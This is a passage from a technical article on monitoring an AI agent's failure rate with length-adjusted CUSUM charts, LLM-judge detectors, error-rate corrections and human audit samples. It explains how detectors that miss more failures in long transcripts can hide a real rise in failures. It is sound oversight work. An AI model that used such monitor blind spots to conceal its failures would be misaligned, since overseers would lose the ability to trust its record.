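The risk estimates need even more data. In the reference period of the invented example, only 100 of the 2,000 weekly sessions are long, and 8 of those fail. With one week of data, the true risk in long sessions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If the operator uses 8% and the true risk is 10%, a chart of long sessions will give false alarms about five times as often as planned. Gandy and Kvaløy found that estimation error had a substantial effect even with 1,000 past cases. To measure the effect, the operator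 can simulate many reference periods from a known risk curve, as *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs based on relative survival models* (2024) describes, and check how often a chart fitted to each one gives false alarms.

If the reference period has few sessions of a given length, counting new sessions of that length separately is safer than extrapolating the curve. It is also safer to have people review a sample of them until there are enough sessions to estimate the risk. About 300 sessions would be enough to estimate a rate near 8% to within three percentage points.

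After a release, scoring the new version against the old curve shows whether it fails more often than the old one at the same context lengths. If the operator accepts the new failure rates, they can fit a new curve so that the chart shows later changes.

### A worked example

Suppose short, medium and long sessions fail 1%, 3% and 8% of the time, and the operator wants to detect a doubling of the odds of failure. The surgical formulas give these scores:

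| Band | Usual risk | Risk if the odds double | Score for a failure | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 2.0% | 0.683 | −0.010 |
| Medium | 3% | 5.8% | 0.664 | −0.030 |
| Long | 8% | 14.8% | 0.616 | −0.077 |

Canceling one failure takes about 69 successes in short sessions but only eight in long ones. The R package by Gomon and colleagues can draw a length-adjusted chart from a fitted logistic regression.

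An unadjusted CUSUM uses the pooled risk of 1.85% for every session, so each failure adds 0.675 and each success subtracts 0.0183. When the length mix moves to 40/35/25, the failure rate rises to 3.45%. The average score per session becomes 0.0345 × 0.675 − 0.9655 × 0.0183, or about 0.0056.

At that pace, the chart would climb from zero to a limit of 4.5 in about 800 sessions. Random variation shortens the average to about 640 sessions, because a cluster of failures can push the chart over the limit but a run of successes cannot take it below zero. The operator would get a false alarm after about two days.

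The length-adjusted chart has an average score of −0.0097 per session under the new mix, so it tends to stay near zero. If the odds of failure double in long sessions only, the average score rises to just 0.0022, because the other three quarters of sessions still pull the chart down. At that rate, a steady climb would take about 2,100 sessions to trigger a signal, but chance matters more when the trend is this weak, and the chart signals after about 770 sessions on average. A chart of long sessions alone would signal after about 700 sessions of all lengths if it climbed steadily, and does so after about 570 on average.

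The table shows the approximate average number of sessions, of all lengths, before each chart signals under the new mix.

| Situation | Unadjusted chart | Length-adjusted chart | Chart of long sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent unchanged | 640 | 10,700 | 20,000 |
| Odds double in long sessions only | 240 | 770 | 570 |
| Odds double at every length | 160 | 300 | 570 |

The unadjusted chart signals first in both cases of real decline, but only because it was already climbing. Its signal would not help the operator tell whether the agent had become worse or the sessions had become longer.

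Adjustment also helps little when the affected band is very small. In the first section's other scenario, the mix moves to 85/13.5/1.5 while the failure rate in long sessions doubles to 16%. The adjusted chart's average score is still negative, about −0.003, so the chart would be slow to signal. A chart of only long sessions would need about 115 sessions to signal, which takes nearly four weeks.

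### False alarms from several charts

With the same limit of 4.5, separate charts for the three length bands together give about as many false alarms as one adjusted chart, because each receives only its own band's sessions. Running the adjusted chart alongside them can double the false alarms, from one every 10,700 sessions to about one every 5,400. At 2,000 sessions a week, that is a false alarm about every 2.7 weeks instead of every 5.4. Running all four may still be worthwhile, because the adjusted chart detects a decline sooner when the agent gets worse at every length, and the separate charts detect it sooner when only one band is affected.

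An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the limit. Each increase of about 0.7 roughly halves their frequency, so a limit of 6.7 would give the adjusted chart about one false alarm a year. At that limit, the chart would take roughly 1,500 sessions instead of 770 to detect a doubling of the odds in long sessions.

With a limit of 4.5, the adjusted chart gives a false alarm about once every 20,000 sessions under the original mix, but almost twice as often under the new one. Dynamic limits would keep the false alarm rate constant.

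Twenty agents, each with 2,000 sessions a week and its own adjusted chart, would together produce nearly four false alarms a week. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, propose limiting the expected share of signals that are false rather than the total number of false alarms. By that standard, twenty signals with one false alarm are more acceptable than two signals that are both false. Gandy and Lau's charts keep running after a signal and have an upper boundary, which helps show when a problem has ended.

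### When a detector decides what failed

The example assumes that the operator knows which sessions failed. In practice, the operator often relies on a detector, commonly a language model that reads the transcript. Such detectors can miss more in very long transcripts, by amounts that differ between models. In Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven models became much less accurate as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five stayed about the same or improved.

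Detectors can also report too many failures in long sessions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. A chart based on their verdicts would greatly overstate failures in long sessions. The analysis does not show that length caused the errors.

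Some detectors miss most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an ordering agent used by food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent's built-in judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed. The judge scored the agent on intent, brand voice and personalisation, so its criteria may not have covered some of the problems.

A detector that misses more failures as sessions get longer can hide a real increase in failures. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of successful sessions. If 1% of sessions fail and it catches 90% of those failures, it flags 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1.4% of all sessions. Now suppose sessions get longer, 3% of them fail, and the detector catches only 30% of those failures. It flags 0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.005, which is also about 1.4%, so the chart stays flat even though the failure rate has tripled.

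### Correcting the flagged rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978. Let f be the share of sessions flagged, s the share of failures that the detector catches, and a the share of successful sessions that it wrongly flags. The true failure rate, θ, satisfies f = sθ + a(1 − θ), so:

θ = (f − a) / (s − a)

In the example, the correction gives 0.00895/0.895, or 1%, before the change, and 0.00885/0.295, or 3%, after it. The correction works only if the detection rate matches the context length. If the operator kept using the 90% detection rate after the change, the corrected rate would be 0.99%, about a third of the true 3%.

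In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied this correction to language model judges. They suggest correcting short and long responses separately before combining the results as future work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

The correction suits monitoring because it still works when the true failure rate changes, provided the detector's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it with human-checked samples whose success rates differed from those of the data being judged. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14. But the correction was less precise, because dividing by s − a magnifies every error when the detector is weak.

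### The human-checked sample

To estimate s and a, reviewers have to check both flagged and unflagged sessions. In the example, 1,000 longer sessions contain 30 failures. The detector catches 9 of them and also flags about 5 successful sessions. Reviewers who read only the 14 flagged sessions would miss the other 21 failures. If they read 100 unflagged sessions, they would find about two of those failures.

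The operator needs such a sample in every length band. Lee and colleagues' formula shows how precise the corrected rate will be. With n sessions judged by the detector, m₁ human-confirmed failures and m₀ human-confirmed successes, the standard error is approximately:

√[f(1 − f)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m₀] / (s − a)

Suppose n is 2,000, m₁ is 50 and m₀ is 1,000. For the detector that catches 30% of failures, the 95% interval around a corrected rate of 3% runs from about 0.4% to 5.6%. For the one that catches 90%, the interval around a corrected rate of 1% runs from about 0.2% to 1.8%.

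Human review alone may therefore be better for long sessions. If 3% of sessions fail, people would have to read about 1,700 randomly chosen sessions to find 50 failures. They could then estimate the failure rate directly to within about 0.8 percentage points, far more precisely than with the corrected detector. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to improve on a direct estimate from the same number of human labels, although one judge was on another benchmark.

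Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit that still makes use of the detector. The operator predicts each session's chance of failure from the detector's verdict and other data, then has people check sessions at random with known probabilities. The estimate is the average prediction plus a correction from the checked sessions:

average of [m + (R/φ)(Y − m)]

Here m is the predicted chance of failure, Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, φ is the session's chance of being checked, and R is 1 if it was checked and 0 otherwise. If people check a tenth of long sessions, each prediction error they find counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the human labels are right and no prediction uses its own session's label.

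In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, then corrected the judge separately in each group. With 600 human labels, the average error was 18.8 percentage points, because only 21% of runs fell into groups with enough labels. With 4,800 labels, it was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of runs kept the error at 1.8 to 2 points. They do not report how many labels the audit required, so it is unclear which method needs fewer.

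Some session lengths may have no human labels. If those sessions make up 20% of the total, the overall success rate could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulated examples, the range was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for small samples, which is to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together while restricting the error rates to ranges that the human labels support. Doing this separately for cases grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. An operator could group cases into length bands instead.

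*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows that the correction can fail badly with too few labels. On a film data set, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human-labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study's labelling form also displayed the judge's verdict, which can bias people towards agreeing with it, so an operator should hide the verdict from reviewers.

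Reviewers also make mistakes, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to human labels within each group of cases. If reviewers catch 95% of failures but wrongly fail 2% of successful sessions, they will report a failure rate of 4.8% when the true rate is 3%. The paper assumes that human error rates are the same in every group, which may not hold if reviewers read long transcripts less carefully.

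### Using the corrected risks on the chart

The CUSUM needs a score for every session, so correcting the overall rate once a month is not enough. The operator can chart the detector's flags and calculate the expected flag rate for each length band. For long sessions with an 8% risk of failure, a detector that catches 30% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of successes should flag 2.9% of sessions. If the odds of failure double, it should flag 4.9%. A flag then scores log(0.0487/0.0286), or 0.53, and no flag scores −0.021.

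This avoids false alarms caused by known detector errors, but it cannot recover failures the detector missed. If the odds of failure double, each long session adds 0.0060 to the chart on average, compared with 0.0257 if the operator knew every outcome, so a chart of long sessions would need roughly four times as many sessions to signal. With a detector that catches 90% of failures, the average is 0.0217, which is not far below 0.0257.

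A release can change the detector's accuracy even if the detector stays the same, because the new agent makes different mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judges assess answers from two models. One measure of a judge's quality is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on this measure for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using the same correction for both models could even make the better one look worse. The operator should therefore collect a new human-checked sample after each release, along with the new risk curve.

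### Shortening the context instead

An operator can also avoid long contexts by capping their length, summarising the history, or starting a fresh session for each part of a job. Suppose this reduced the risk in long sessions from 8% to 3%. After the move to 40/35/25, the overall failure rate would be 2.2% instead of 3.45%. An unadjusted chart would then give a false alarm roughly every 5,000 sessions instead of every 640, so length adjustment would matter much less. The operator would have to test whether the risk falls that far, especially since summaries can omit a user's prohibitions.

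All three methods change the recorded context lengths. A cap stops new data for the longest band, so the old risk estimate for that band may no longer apply if the operator later raises the cap.

Summarising a long session shortens its context, so the session's next actions are counted in the short band. If these actions fail more often than others in that band, the band's failure rate will rise and the agent will appear to have got worse. The operator should therefore estimate a separate failure risk for summarised sessions.

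When an operator splits long jobs into fresh sessions, each session no longer covers a whole job. Suppose the operator splits each of the 500 weekly long sessions into four short ones, and 40 of the 500 jobs still fail, each in one of its four sessions. There are still 69 failures a week, but they now occur in 3,500 sessions instead of 2,000, so the raw failure rate falls from 3.45% to 2.0%, which looks like an improvement. The expected number of failures on the length-adjusted chart is only 49, so the chart would probably signal a decline in performance within a week or two. To find out whether splitting helped, the operator has to link the sessions that belong to each job and count failed jobs.
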